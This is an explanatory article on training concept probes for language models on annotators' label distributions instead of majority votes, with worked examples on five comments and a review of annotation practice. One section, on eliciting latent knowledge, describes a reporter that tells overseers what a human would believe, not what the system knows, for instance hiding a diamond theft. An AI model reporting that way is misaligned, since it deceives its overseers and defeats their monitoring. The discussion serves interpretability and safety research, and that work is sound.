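# Training concept probes on annotator label distributions instead of majority votes

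## Concept probes and the labels they are trained on

A concept probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a neural network computes while processing a text or an image and outputs the probability that a human concept, such as rudeness or danger, is present. Researchers use probes to study what information a network holds and to monitor language models as they run, with little extra computation. Training a probe requires labeled examples. For a concept like rudeness, the labels usually come from people, and when people disagree, the usual procedure is to keep only the majority label. An alternative is to train the probe on the full distribution of labels, or on each person's labels separately. Whether either method gives a better probe depends partly on the probe's purpose, because predicting what people would say is a different task from finding out what concept the network uses.

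### Activations and linear probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. An activation, written h, is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute one activation per token at every layer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a token's activation as a running sum, in which each layer adds its output to those of the earlier layers, so the activation at layer 20 contains contributions from all the layers before it.

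In Llama-3-8B, an open model with 32 layers, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. A comment produces one activation per token, but a probe needs a single activation for the whole comment. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in *What are They Thinking?* and tried two ways of getting that single activation. They either used the activation of the last token, which can carry information from all the text before it, or averaged the activations of all tokens.

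A linear probe then computes

q = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The list w contains one weight for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b shifts that sum. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any score z into a number between 0 and 1. For example, scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 become 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. The result q is the probe's estimate of the probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the network unchanged.

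Each activation is a point in a space with many dimensions (4,096 for Llama-3-8B). The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, and the vector w is perpendicular to it. Moving an activation along w raises the score, while moving it parallel to the boundary leaves the score unchanged. This is true of any linear probe, whatever its labels. Calling w the direction *of rudeness* also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is an empirical claim. As Barez and colleagues state it, a direction in activation space can represent a concept, an activation's position along that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation changes the network's behaviour to match. They find support for a weak version, which covers only some concepts, and list counterexamples such as features spread over several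 interacting subspaces.

Some evidence supports reading the position along w as "how much". *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested probes for environmental, social and governance content on ten-sentence paragraphs, varying how many sentences dealt with the concept. For a probe on averaged activations, the rank correlation between score and number of concept sentences was between 0.82 and 0.93 across four models and three concepts. However, this result concerns the amount of relevant content in a text, and extending it to the share of people who find a comment rude requires a further assumption.

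Good accuracy does not guarantee that w points at the intended concept either. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes on an image network for 148 objects, such as horses and cars. They then trained a second set of probes, using as "positive" examples only images that the first probe had wrongly flagged as containing the object. The second set still averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary probes. Much of the ordinary probes' success therefore probably came from things that tend to accompany the object. Even a probe without this fault may detect information that the network contains but never uses.

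### The labelling function

A rule or procedure has to supply the labels. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call it the labelling function in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks. The function assigns each input a value for the concept, which need not be yes or no. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, trained probes on statements labelled true, false or neither. A fraction between 0 and 1 would also fit the definition.

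The present-or-absent format nevertheless dominates. It goes back to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced concept activation vectors. Linear probes already existed, but this method let users define the concept. To find a vector for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things as positive examples and random photographs as negative ones, then runs both sets through an image network. A linear classifier is trained to separate the two groups of activations, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector. The positive set could be small, and some of the paper's experiments used 30 images from a search engine.

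The analyst defines the concept by choosing the examples. Few people would object to the choices for stripes, but people disagree about which comments belong in the positive set for rudeness, and the format has no place to record that disagreement. Sharkey and colleagues identify this as a general limit of probing, saying that it works only for concepts that researchers have defined precisely enough to produce high-quality data. Even contrast-consistent search, which needs much less supervision, requires datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

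### Five comments and a hundred annotators

Suppose 100 annotators read five online comments, A to E, and answer yes or no to whether each one is rude. A comment's vote share, p, is the fraction of annotators who say yes. Its majority-vote label, also called a hard label, is the answer most of them gave.

| Comment | Annotators who say "rude" | Vote share p | Majority-vote label | Annotators outvoted | Entropy of the votes |
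|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.12 | no | 12 | 0.367 |
| B | 27 | 0.27 | no | 27 | 0.583 |
| C | 50 | 0.50 | tie | – | 0.693 |
| D | 73 | 0.73 | yes | 27 | 0.583 |
| E | 88 | 0.88 | yes | 12 | 0.367 |

Majority voting gives A and B one label and D and E the other. A comment that 51 of 100 annotators found rude would get the same label as one that all 100 found rude. Comment C has no majority, so whoever prepares the data must drop it, label it at random or apply some other tie-breaking rule. One more annotator would have decided its label. Majority labels sort the comments into two groups at most, which loses the order from least to most rude that the vote counts show.

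The five vote shares are the sigmoids of the scores −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so a probe whose outputs matched the votes would space the comments evenly along w. Matching the majority labels only requires A and B to fall on one side of the boundary and D and E on the other.

The vote share loses information too, because it doesn't record who cast each vote. The 27 people who found B rude may include all 12 who found A rude, or none of them. Only the disaggregated votes, a table with one row for each pair of annotator and comment, preserve this information.

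### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

The last column of the table measures disagreement. For a yes-or-no question the entropy of the votes is

H(p) = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

with natural logarithms. It is zero when everybody agrees and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693, at an even split. A and E have the same entropy because it depends only on how divided the annotators are, whichever side wins. A hard label always has an entropy of zero.

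Cross-entropy compares the votes with the probe's output:

H(p, q) = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

This is also the usual training loss. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form for a probe, with a label of 0 or 1 instead of p, an average over all sentences, and a penalty on the size of w. Replacing that single label with the label distribution (here p and 1 − p) produces soft cross-entropy.

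The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the part of the cross-entropy that the probe could still remove:

KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p)

The KL divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The order of the arguments matters. With p = 0.73 and q = 0.50 the divergence is 0.110, and swapping them gives 0.119. H(p) depends only on the annotators' votes, so a probe that minimises cross-entropy also minimises KL divergence. The lowest average cross-entropy a probe can reach is 0.519, when it reproduces all five vote shares exactly.

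Comment D shows how the choice of label changes what training rewards.

| Probe output q on comment D | Loss with the majority label (yes) | Cross-entropy with the votes | KL divergence from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.110 |
| 0.73 | 0.315 | 0.583 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.846 | 0.263 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.251 | 0.667 |

The majority-label loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, regardless of the 27 people who disagreed. If the target is the votes instead, the loss is lowest at q = 0.73 and rises steeply above that. On comment E, an output of 0.95 has the same majority-label loss of 0.051, but its divergence from the votes is 0.038, about a seventh of the divergence for D.

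In practice, hard labels can push a probe's outputs very close to 0 or 1, because activations usually have far more dimensions than there are training examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept, and logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. When this happens, no finite weights minimize the loss, so the weights grow for as long as training continues and the outputs on the training examples approach 0 and 1. A penalty on the size of w stops the growth, but the outputs then depend partly on the strength of the penalty, so an output of 0.9 is no evidence that 90 people in 100 would say yes.

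### How researchers label probe data now

Probe builders commonly reduce a graded or contested judgement to two classes before training. For example, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used a separate classifier to score the toxicity of a language model's responses from 0 to 1. It then labelled responses scoring 0.5 or more "toxic" and the rest "non-toxic", and trained the probe on those labels. A response with a score of 0.51 therefore got the same label as one with 0.99.

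Abdelwahab and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write pairs of short texts, one with a concept such as ambition and one without it. GPT-4o then labelled each text using a separate prompt, which they refined until the model's labels matched more than 90% of at least 360 human labels. They kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels. When the trained probe's output was above 0.5, they counted the concept as present.

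In other work, the labels come from human panels. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, trained probes to find which of two chatbot answers a language model "really" judges better. They ended the prompt once with the first answer as the choice and once with the second, then fitted a logistic regression to the difference between the two activations. One of their datasets was MT-Bench, a set of such comparisons on which the human judges had agreed about 80% of the time. The ground truth was the panel's majority vote, so a comparison that split the judges counted as much as a unanimous one. The probes reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of roughly 0.8 against these labels. That score does not separate errors on comparisons that divided the judges from errors on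 comparisons that every judge found easy, which are very different kinds of failure.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) removed the unclear cases. Their paper, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, concerns conversations in which a language model's output could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o gave each text two scores from 1 to 10, one for how high the stakes were and one for its own confidence. McKenzie and colleagues labelled texts with stakes of 1 to 3 "low-stakes" and those with stakes of 8 to 10 "high-stakes". They discarded texts scored 4 to 7, along with any on which GPT-4o's confidence was low. The confidence cut-off was 8 for the training data, but for the evaluation data the paper gives 8 in one place and 6 in another.

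The filter removed texts that one model classed as unclear, which are not necessarily the texts people disagree about. To check the labels, McKenzie and colleagues rated 20 texts from each of their six evaluation datasets themselves, with two raters per text. Although these datasets had already been filtered, the two raters gave the same high-or-low verdict only 78% of the time. On a set of prompts that often called for cultural background knowledge, they agreed 58% of the time, though with so few texts that figure is uncertain by about 21 points either way. The raters agreed with GPT-4o more often than with each other, 87% overall. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the concept is "fuzzy, subjective and context-dependent" and that their probes may simply have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of it.

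Clean labels are a reasonable choice for a monitor meant to catch obvious cases. A filter of this kind would certainly remove C from the five comments, and a strict one would leave only A and E. The resulting probe would still output a number for C, even though it was not trained on a label for C.

A labelling function can use three alternatives to the majority label. Suppose 27 of 100 annotators label comment B "yes" and 73 label it "no", so the majority label is "no". The first alternative is to train the probe on the label distribution, 27% yes and 73% no. The second is to keep every label with a record of who gave it, so that each annotator can have a separate probe. The third is to ignore the annotators and use the model's own classification of comment B when it answers a question about the comment or acts on it.

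## Deciding whether the probe should read human verdicts or the model's own concept

A probe for rudeness can have any of three targets. The simplest is what people would say about a comment, which the vote share measures. The second is the model's prediction of what people would say, an internal variable that the model may or may not rely on. The third is the model's own concept, the internal variable, if there is one, that drives how the model classifies a comment when it answers a question about it or acts on it.

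The three can differ on a comment such as C, which 50 of the 100 annotators found rude. Suppose a language model moderates the forum where the five comments appeared. It has learned from human writing how people react to remarks like C, and it correctly predicts an even split. But it still deletes C as plainly rude. The last two columns below are invented for illustration.

| Comment | Vote share | Model's prediction of human verdicts | Model's own concept, as a probability |
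|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| E | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A probe that outputs 0.50 for C and one that outputs 0.95 could both be correct, because they would measure different things. In another model, the last two columns might be identical. A model trained to give answers that people approve of might decide whether C is rude by predicting what people would say, so its own concept would be its prediction of human verdicts.

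### What an output of 0.5 means

A probe's output can be ambiguous even when its target is known. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways researchers read a classifier's probabilities. Some read them as confidence in being right, so that out of 100 predictions with a probability of 0.9, about 90 should be correct. Others read them as the share of people who would choose a label, so that 0.9 means 90% of some population would choose that label for that particular input.

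A classifier can do perfectly on the first reading and badly on the second. The five vote shares average 0.50, so half of all the annotators' verdicts are "rude", and a probe that had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every comment would be perfectly calibrated. Its output would match the vote share for C but not for the other four comments. Baan and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of the usual calibration measure, which a classifier can minimise by always outputting the overall label frequencies.

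If we read an output of 0.5 for comment C as confidence, it means that C is as likely to be rude as not, so someone should check. If we read it as a share, it means that half of people would call C rude, and that estimate may be very well supported. If the target is the model's own concept, it means that C is close to the model's dividing line between rude and not rude.

Another interpretation is that C is half rude. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (Emerson, 2020) compares two treatments of vague words. Fuzzy logic assigns degrees of truth between 0 and 1, while probabilistic accounts keep true and false and express uncertainty about which applies. Emerson sees little reason to prefer either for a single concept, but they behave differently when words combine into sentences.

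Baan and colleagues conclude that one number should not represent both variation among people and the chance of error. They would use the predicted distribution for the variation and estimate the chance of error separately, for example with a second module or an ensemble of models. Ordinary training gives a classifier no way to represent uncertainty about whether its output is correct. The same is true of a probe, because fitting it produces one w and one b. Training several probes on different samples of the data would show whether an output of 0.5 is stable or could easily have been 0.2.

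### Whether a distribution can be ground truth

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that for ambiguous inputs the label distribution is the ground truth. If three annotators see a cat in a picture and two see a dog, a classifier trained on "cat" learns to be more certain than the evidence supports. In the paper's experiment, training on distributions brought classifiers closer to human votes.

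*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the differing views can't all hold. She argues that a single true label makes sense for a question like "What is the capital of Italy?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?"

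This position is persuasive for rudeness. It is hard to say what could make C rude other than how people take it, and "half of people find it rude" describes C better than either single label. However, the distribution is ground truth only about a particular population. Baan and colleagues warn that an overall distribution may represent none of a population's subgroups. The vote share also mixes real variation with mistakes, and Plank lists separating the two as an open problem.

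Singh and colleagues also treat vote shares as confidence. They prefer a model that expresses 60% confidence on an ambiguous case to one that falsely claims certainty. But when votes split 60–40, a model can be completely confident that 60% of people would say yes. The terminology reflects the same difficulty. They call the spread of votes "epistemic" uncertainty, a word that Baan and colleagues reserve for uncertainty about the model's errors. Baan and colleagues class variation among people as "aleatoric", meaning that it belongs to the data and a better model would not remove it.

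The opposing position is that every input has one correct label and that disagreement is error. This is true by design for some tasks. Baan and colleagues cite a distinction between descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own beliefs, and prescriptive annotation, which asks them all to apply one standard. If a forum's rules define a rude comment as one that insults another user, an annotator who labels a direct insult as not rude has made a mistake.

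Under this assumption, the vote share is the wrong target. Suppose each annotator independently gives the correct answer with probability 0.7, and the two answers were equally likely before the vote. Comment D received 73 votes for "rude" and 27 against, a lead of 46. The odds that D is rude are then (0.7/0.3)^46, or more than 10^16 to one, so a probe should output almost 1 for D, well above the vote share of 0.73.

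The five comments contradict a prediction of the same assumption. If 100 annotators are each right 70% of the time, vote shares should cluster around 0.3 and 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 around each. The vote share of C is more than four standard deviations from both. Error rates that differ between comments could explain any vote share, but for C they would mean that the annotators did no better than tossing a coin. Their votes would then give no evidence of what the correct label is, or that there is one.

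Research on vague words also counts against treating all disagreement as error. Emerson describes an experiment in which participants named drawings of cups, mugs and bowls. They used the words consistently for typical objects and inconsistently for intermediate ones. Even one person may name a borderline object differently at different times. Careful annotators would therefore give inconsistent answers about borderline cases of a vague concept.

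Both positions concern the correct label for a comment. That label matters less to someone who wants to understand a model, because the model may use a concept that no annotator would accept. A third position, suited to this purpose, is to use human labels to find a candidate variable inside the model, and then check the model's behaviour to confirm that it uses that variable.

### Translators and simulators

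A well-known argument from AI safety shows why the confirmation is necessary. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. The developers train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Humans watch the videos and supply the training answers.

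Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would answer after watching the video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". But whenever the human answers in the training data are right, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If a human answer is wrong, the simulator reproduces the mistake and gets a lower loss than the translator.

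A linear probe is a simple reporter that computes one weighted sum, so it can't simulate a person's reasoning by itself. It can act as a simulator only if the model has already computed a prediction of human verdicts and the activation contains it. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, which a reporter could plausibly reuse. The same concern applies to language models because they learn from human writing.

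The five comments show how the choice of labels can matter. Suppose the model's prediction of human verdicts and its own concept lie along separate directions in the activation, with the values in the first table. An analyst who trains on majority labels drops C because its votes are tied. The two directions have identical values on A, B, D and E, so both give the same loss and the analyst can't use these labels to choose between them.

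If the analyst trains on all five vote shares instead, the direction for the model's prediction fits them exactly and reaches the minimum cross-entropy of 0.519. The direction for the model's own concept reaches only 0.596, even with the best scale and offset, because it gives C the highest score of the five comments although only half of the annotators found C rude. Training on vote shares therefore selects the direction for the model's prediction. Any information about people's reactions that doesn't affect the model's own verdicts can have this effect.

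Christiano and colleagues argue that any arbitrariness in human answers gives the simulator an advantage. One remedy they propose is a more forgiving loss, which penalises an answer only if a person is confident that an alternative is better. For comment C, such a loss might penalise neither 0.50 nor 0.95, whereas soft cross-entropy is 0.693 at 0.50 and 1.524 at 0.95. Their advice therefore conflicts with training on label distributions when inputs are contested.

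The analogy between the diamond and rudeness is imperfect. Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to clearly wrong answers to straightforward questions and set border cases aside. C is a border case, and no hidden fact about it corresponds to the theft of the diamond. But in both cases, a good match with human answers doesn't reveal which internal variable produced it.

Variety in the answers also doesn't show whether a reporter is simulating a human. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to sample from the possibilities a simulated human would consider.

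### Why vote shares may still locate the model's own concept

A good defense of vote shares is that the model may have learned a graded concept of rudeness close to the human one. If people use "rude" consistently for clear cases and inconsistently for borderline ones, the text the model was trained on should show the same pattern. If the graded concept also drives the model's own verdicts, a probe that matches the votes will find it.

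The probe can find the right direction even if the model's standards differ from people's. Suppose a stricter model gives the five comments scores of −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 on its own concept, which are twice the human scores (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2) plus 3. The model classifies B, C, D and E as rude, while most annotators call only D and E rude. Since training adjusts a probe's scale and offset, a probe along the model's direction can still reproduce every vote share, but its outputs give the annotators' verdicts. To predict the model's verdicts, the analyst must move the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.18, the vote share at which the model's score is zero.

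Majority labels would be a worse guide to this model. They mark B as "not rude", although the model classifies it as rude, and they determine only which side of the boundary each comment falls on. A vote share p determines the score itself, ln(p/(1 − p)), so an exact fit rules out more directions. Many directions would still fit with thousands of dimensions and few comments.

The argument depends on whether the model's own concept ranks comments roughly as people do. The strict model's concept does, and vote shares locate it better than majority labels do. For the model that treats C as ruder than D and E, vote shares instead make the probe predict human verdicts. The probe fits the votes perfectly in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell from the fit which kind of model they have.

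### Criteria for saying that a model represents a concept

Philosophers disagree about how much a successful probe establishes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that explains representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. If that is all representation requires, a successful probe is direct evidence of it. The moderating model would then represent both the likely human verdicts on C and its own, but we still wouldn't know which one leads it to delete the comment.

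Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more. Activations represent a property, on this account, if they meet three criteria:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

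A probe can show that the first criterion is met. Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label, and a probe's loss gives a lower bound on that reduction. For a random annotator judging a random one of the five comments, the uncertainty about the verdict is 0.693 without the activation. A probe that matches the vote shares reduces it by 0.174, to 0.519. With majority labels for A, B, D and E, a perfect probe reduces the uncertainty from 0.693 to zero. This reduction is larger because majority voting has removed the part of the verdict that depends on who is judging, not because the model holds more information about rudeness.

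Testing whether a system uses information about a property requires changing the activation. Harding proposes an intervention that makes probes for the property less certain while barely affecting probes for other properties. If the system's performance then worsens in the expected way, the system was using the information.

This test doesn't work for C because a probe that matches the votes already outputs 0.5, the most uncertain value possible, so no intervention can make it less certain. Another intervention in Harding's framework would work. It pushes the probe's output towards a chosen distribution. An analyst could push the output for C towards 0.1 and see whether the model still deletes the comment.

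The requirement to leave other properties unchanged is hard to meet here because "rude" and "people would call it rude" are closely related. If an analyst can't change one without the other, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. The most useful test inputs are therefore those where the model's own verdicts differ from its predictions of human verdicts.

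Harding's criteria are relative to a task. The moderating model might use its prediction of human verdicts when someone asks it to forecast a survey, but not when it deletes comments. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Applying that criterion to a contested concept requires a standard of correctness. A score of 0.95 for C is an error when measured against the votes, but the votes aren't a standard for the model's own concept.

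In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for belief-like representations: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Accuracy can be tested only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being both true and believed by most Westerners. A probe trained to detect truth may therefore have found one of those properties instead. The problem is worse for a rudeness probe trained on majority votes, because "rude" and "most annotators would call it rude" coincide on every labelled example by construction.

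Coherence requires, among other things, that the probabilities of related statements obey the rules of probability. Vote shares always obey these rules when each annotator is consistent, but majority labels can break them. Suppose one annotator finds a comment both rude and sarcastic, a second finds it only rude, and a third finds it only sarcastic. The majority labels are then "rude", "sarcastic" and "not both", which contradict each other. The vote shares are 2/3 for rude, 2/3 for sarcastic and 1/3 for both, which are consistent.

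However, a prediction of human votes can be as coherent as the model's own concept, so a coherence test can't distinguish them. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about truth: "believed by most Westerners" can also pass a coherence test. Uniformity has the same limitation, because a prediction of human verdicts could work equally well for forum comments and emails. The remaining criterion is use. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it hard to test for beliefs because researchers don't know the overall algorithm that turns a model's beliefs into text. Use is easier to test for a narrow verdict, such as whether to delete a comment, because the analyst knows which output should change.

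### Choosing a target

The suitable target depends on what the analyst wants to learn, and so does the meaning of an output of 0.5.

| Purpose | Suitable target | Meaning of an output of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how a population would judge a text | Label distribution from that population | Half of the population would say yes |
| Predict how one person would judge it | That person's rows in the disaggregated votes | The probe can't tell which answer the person would give |
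| Apply a written rule with a correct answer | A single label, checked against the rule | The probe can't tell whether the rule applies |
| Find the model's prediction of human verdicts | Label distribution, with a test of whether the model's forecasts depend on the direction found | The model may be predicting an even split |
| Find the model's own concept | The model's own verdicts, or vote shares to locate a candidate; in both cases, interventions to confirm use | With the model's verdicts as target, the model is near its dividing line; with vote shares, people are evenly split |

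## Collecting votes that can serve as a distribution

Even when human verdicts are the right target for a probe, a vote share can misrepresent them. Some of the disagreement may come from a badly worded question or inattentive annotators, and a handful of people is too few to measure the remaining disagreement precisely. Researchers can fix much of this while collecting the votes, but very little afterwards.

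### Six sources of disagreement

Annotators may disagree about whether a comment is rude because "rude" is vague, which leaves some comments borderline however carefully people read them. A comment can also be ambiguous. "Oh, that's just perfect" may be sincere or sarcastic. Annotators may agree on which comments are ruder but have different thresholds for saying yes. They may have different values, so that one objects to swearing and another to condescension. Unclear instructions can leave some people judging the writer's tone and others the writer's intention. Carelessness also causes some disagreement.

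The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. A probe meant to predict human verdicts should learn the effects of vagueness, ambiguity, thresholds and values, because all four affect how people would judge a new comment. Confusion about the task and carelessness mostly reflect how one particular set of votes was produced.

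| Source | How it shows in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Vague concept | One person gives different answers on different days, mainly about borderline comments | Keep the votes |
| Ambiguous comment | Written reasons describe different readings of the text | Keep the votes, or supply the missing context |
| Different thresholds | Some people say yes more often, but everyone ranks the comments alike | Keep the votes and the annotators' identities |
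| Different values | People rank the comments differently, and do so consistently over time | Keep the votes and the annotators' identities |
| Unclear instructions | Written reasons describe different tasks | Rewrite the instructions and collect new votes |
| Carelessness | Wrong answers to easy questions, and changed answers about clear comments | Remove the vote or the annotator |

Disaggregated votes can show whether annotators differ in their thresholds or in their values. If they differ only in their thresholds, their votes are nested: all 12 people who found comment A rude are among the 27 who found B rude, and all 27 also found C, D and E rude. If some people found A rude but not D, thresholds alone can't explain the votes.

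### Asking the same person twice

Psychologists have measured how often people change their minds about borderline cases. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes a study in which people narrowly accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and narrowly rejected sponges. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had people judge items like these in two sessions. People changed their answers on borderline items up to 22% of the time.

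In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on four language tasks, using 50 texts per task that earlier annotators had disagreed on. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled every text twice, two weeks apart. On the offensive-language task, two annotators disagreed with each other 31.7% of the time, and annotators contradicted their own earlier answers 25.6% of the time.

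These two numbers give a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. If each person's two answers to a text are independent draws from that person's probabilities, the gap of 6.1 points is the part due to these differences, about a fifth of the total. If some people remembered and repeated their first answer, the true part is smaller. The rest could come from vagueness, ambiguity or inattention.

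To tell these cases apart, Abercrombie and colleagues proposed classifying texts as subjective when people disagree with each other but not with themselves, and as ambiguous or difficult when they do both. To check this rule, two researchers classified the texts by hand as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications showed no significant relationship with the agreement figures, and the two researchers often disagreed with each other. Repeated votes therefore measure instability well but don't identify its cause.

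Repeating some texts within a single labelling job, without telling the annotators, takes less work. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, included 80 such repeats. One annotator gave the same label both times in 61 cases and the other in 67, although few of the changes involved the label "annoying". The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. An annotator's threshold can evidently drift, which is a good reason to shuffle the texts and record the date of every vote.

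Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe these contributions in one statistical model. The label that annotator i gives text j on occasion t follows

Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

Here μ_j is the shared interpretation of the text, and δ_ij is the annotator's lasting departure from it. The term β_j is the text's difficulty or ambiguity, ρ_i is a tendency the annotator shows on all texts, such as strictness, and σ_ijt is momentary noise. Researchers can separate δ_ij from σ_ijt only if the same person votes on the same text more than once.

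### Asking for reasons

Written reasons can show whether an unusual vote was a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 combinations of label and reason without seeing who had written them, and accepted 89% of the ones they had written themselves.

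Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own reason for it. Removing these errors reduced the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variation came from labels that at least one annotator who gave them still supported. The criterion is imperfect, since in one case an annotator rejected their own earlier reason although two of the other three annotators accepted it.

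Chew and colleagues applied their model to these judgements and found that the annotators' strictness in accepting reasons varied about as much as the difficulty of the texts (standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.97 on a log-odds scale). Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasons more readily than other pairs did. Both findings indicate lasting differences between people, but four annotators are too few to measure them precisely, and a pair may agree because they use the same shortcut.

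Annotators' reasons can also reveal differences that don't show up in their votes. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave the same label based on different readings in about 13% of cases. Likewise, annotators could vote unanimously on comment E even if some object to its wording and others to its message.

### Removing careless annotators without removing dissent

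Researchers usually detect careless annotators by how often they disagree with everyone else. This doesn't work when the researchers want to measure disagreement, because it also removes annotators who sincerely hold a minority view.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, screened annotators with easy questions, on which more than 95% of 50 people had agreed. New annotators had to answer five of these correctly, and about 10% of the later questions were of the same kind. Anyone who scored below 75% on them, or got four in a row wrong, could not continue. Annotators could disagree freely on all other questions. On the two main sets of texts, 40% of applicants failed the entry test, and the later checks removed another 14% of annotators.

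Another method is to check whether an annotator's labels are consistent with one another. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues use a language model to estimate this consistency and try to separate poor work from sincere differences of opinion. An annotator with unusual but stable values could still look inconsistent if the language model doesn't detect the pattern.

Blank answers should be kept separate from "no" votes. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three people label emotions in 1,677 sentences of a Hemingway novel. Two of them marked a main emotion in 1,593 and 1,369 sentences, but the third did so in only 184, and these were not the sentences with the clearest emotions. Annotators could choose "no emotion", so Ohman and Koufakou treated the blanks as missing data. Counting them as "no" would have lowered every vote share.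 The F1 agreement score between the first and third annotators was 0.08 with blanks counted as "no" and 0.39 on the sentences that the third had labelled.

### How many annotators a vote share needs

If N annotators are a random sample from a population in which a fraction p would say yes, the standard error of their vote share is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

The table applies this to comments C and D, treating their vote shares among the 100 annotators as the true ones.

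| Annotators | Standard error for C (p = 0.50) | Standard error for D (p = 0.73) | Chance of a wrong majority on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 12.6% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 2.9%, plus a 7.5% chance of a tie |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.06 | below 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | below 0.1% |

Five annotators would give D the wrong majority label about one time in eight. Five votes per comment are also too few to show reliably that E is ruder than D, because the true shares differ by 0.15 and the standard error of the difference is 0.25. With 50 annotators per comment, the standard error falls to 0.08.

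A narrow majority is much less reliable. When five annotators split 3–2 on D, the odds that the majority is right are p³(1 − p)² to p²(1 − p)³, which simplifies to 0.73 to 0.27. The majority is therefore wrong 27% of the time. Nie and colleagues observed similar rates in two datasets. They collected 100 new votes per text on texts where only three of the original five annotators had chosen the majority label. The majority label changed for 25% of these texts in one dataset and 32% in the other.

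Precise vote shares matter most for evaluation, because sampling error there limits the score that even a perfect probe can reach. In training, errors in individual shares partly cancel out over many comments. Still, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues found in *Learning from Disagreement* that training on soft labels alone worked best when each item had many judgements from good annotators.

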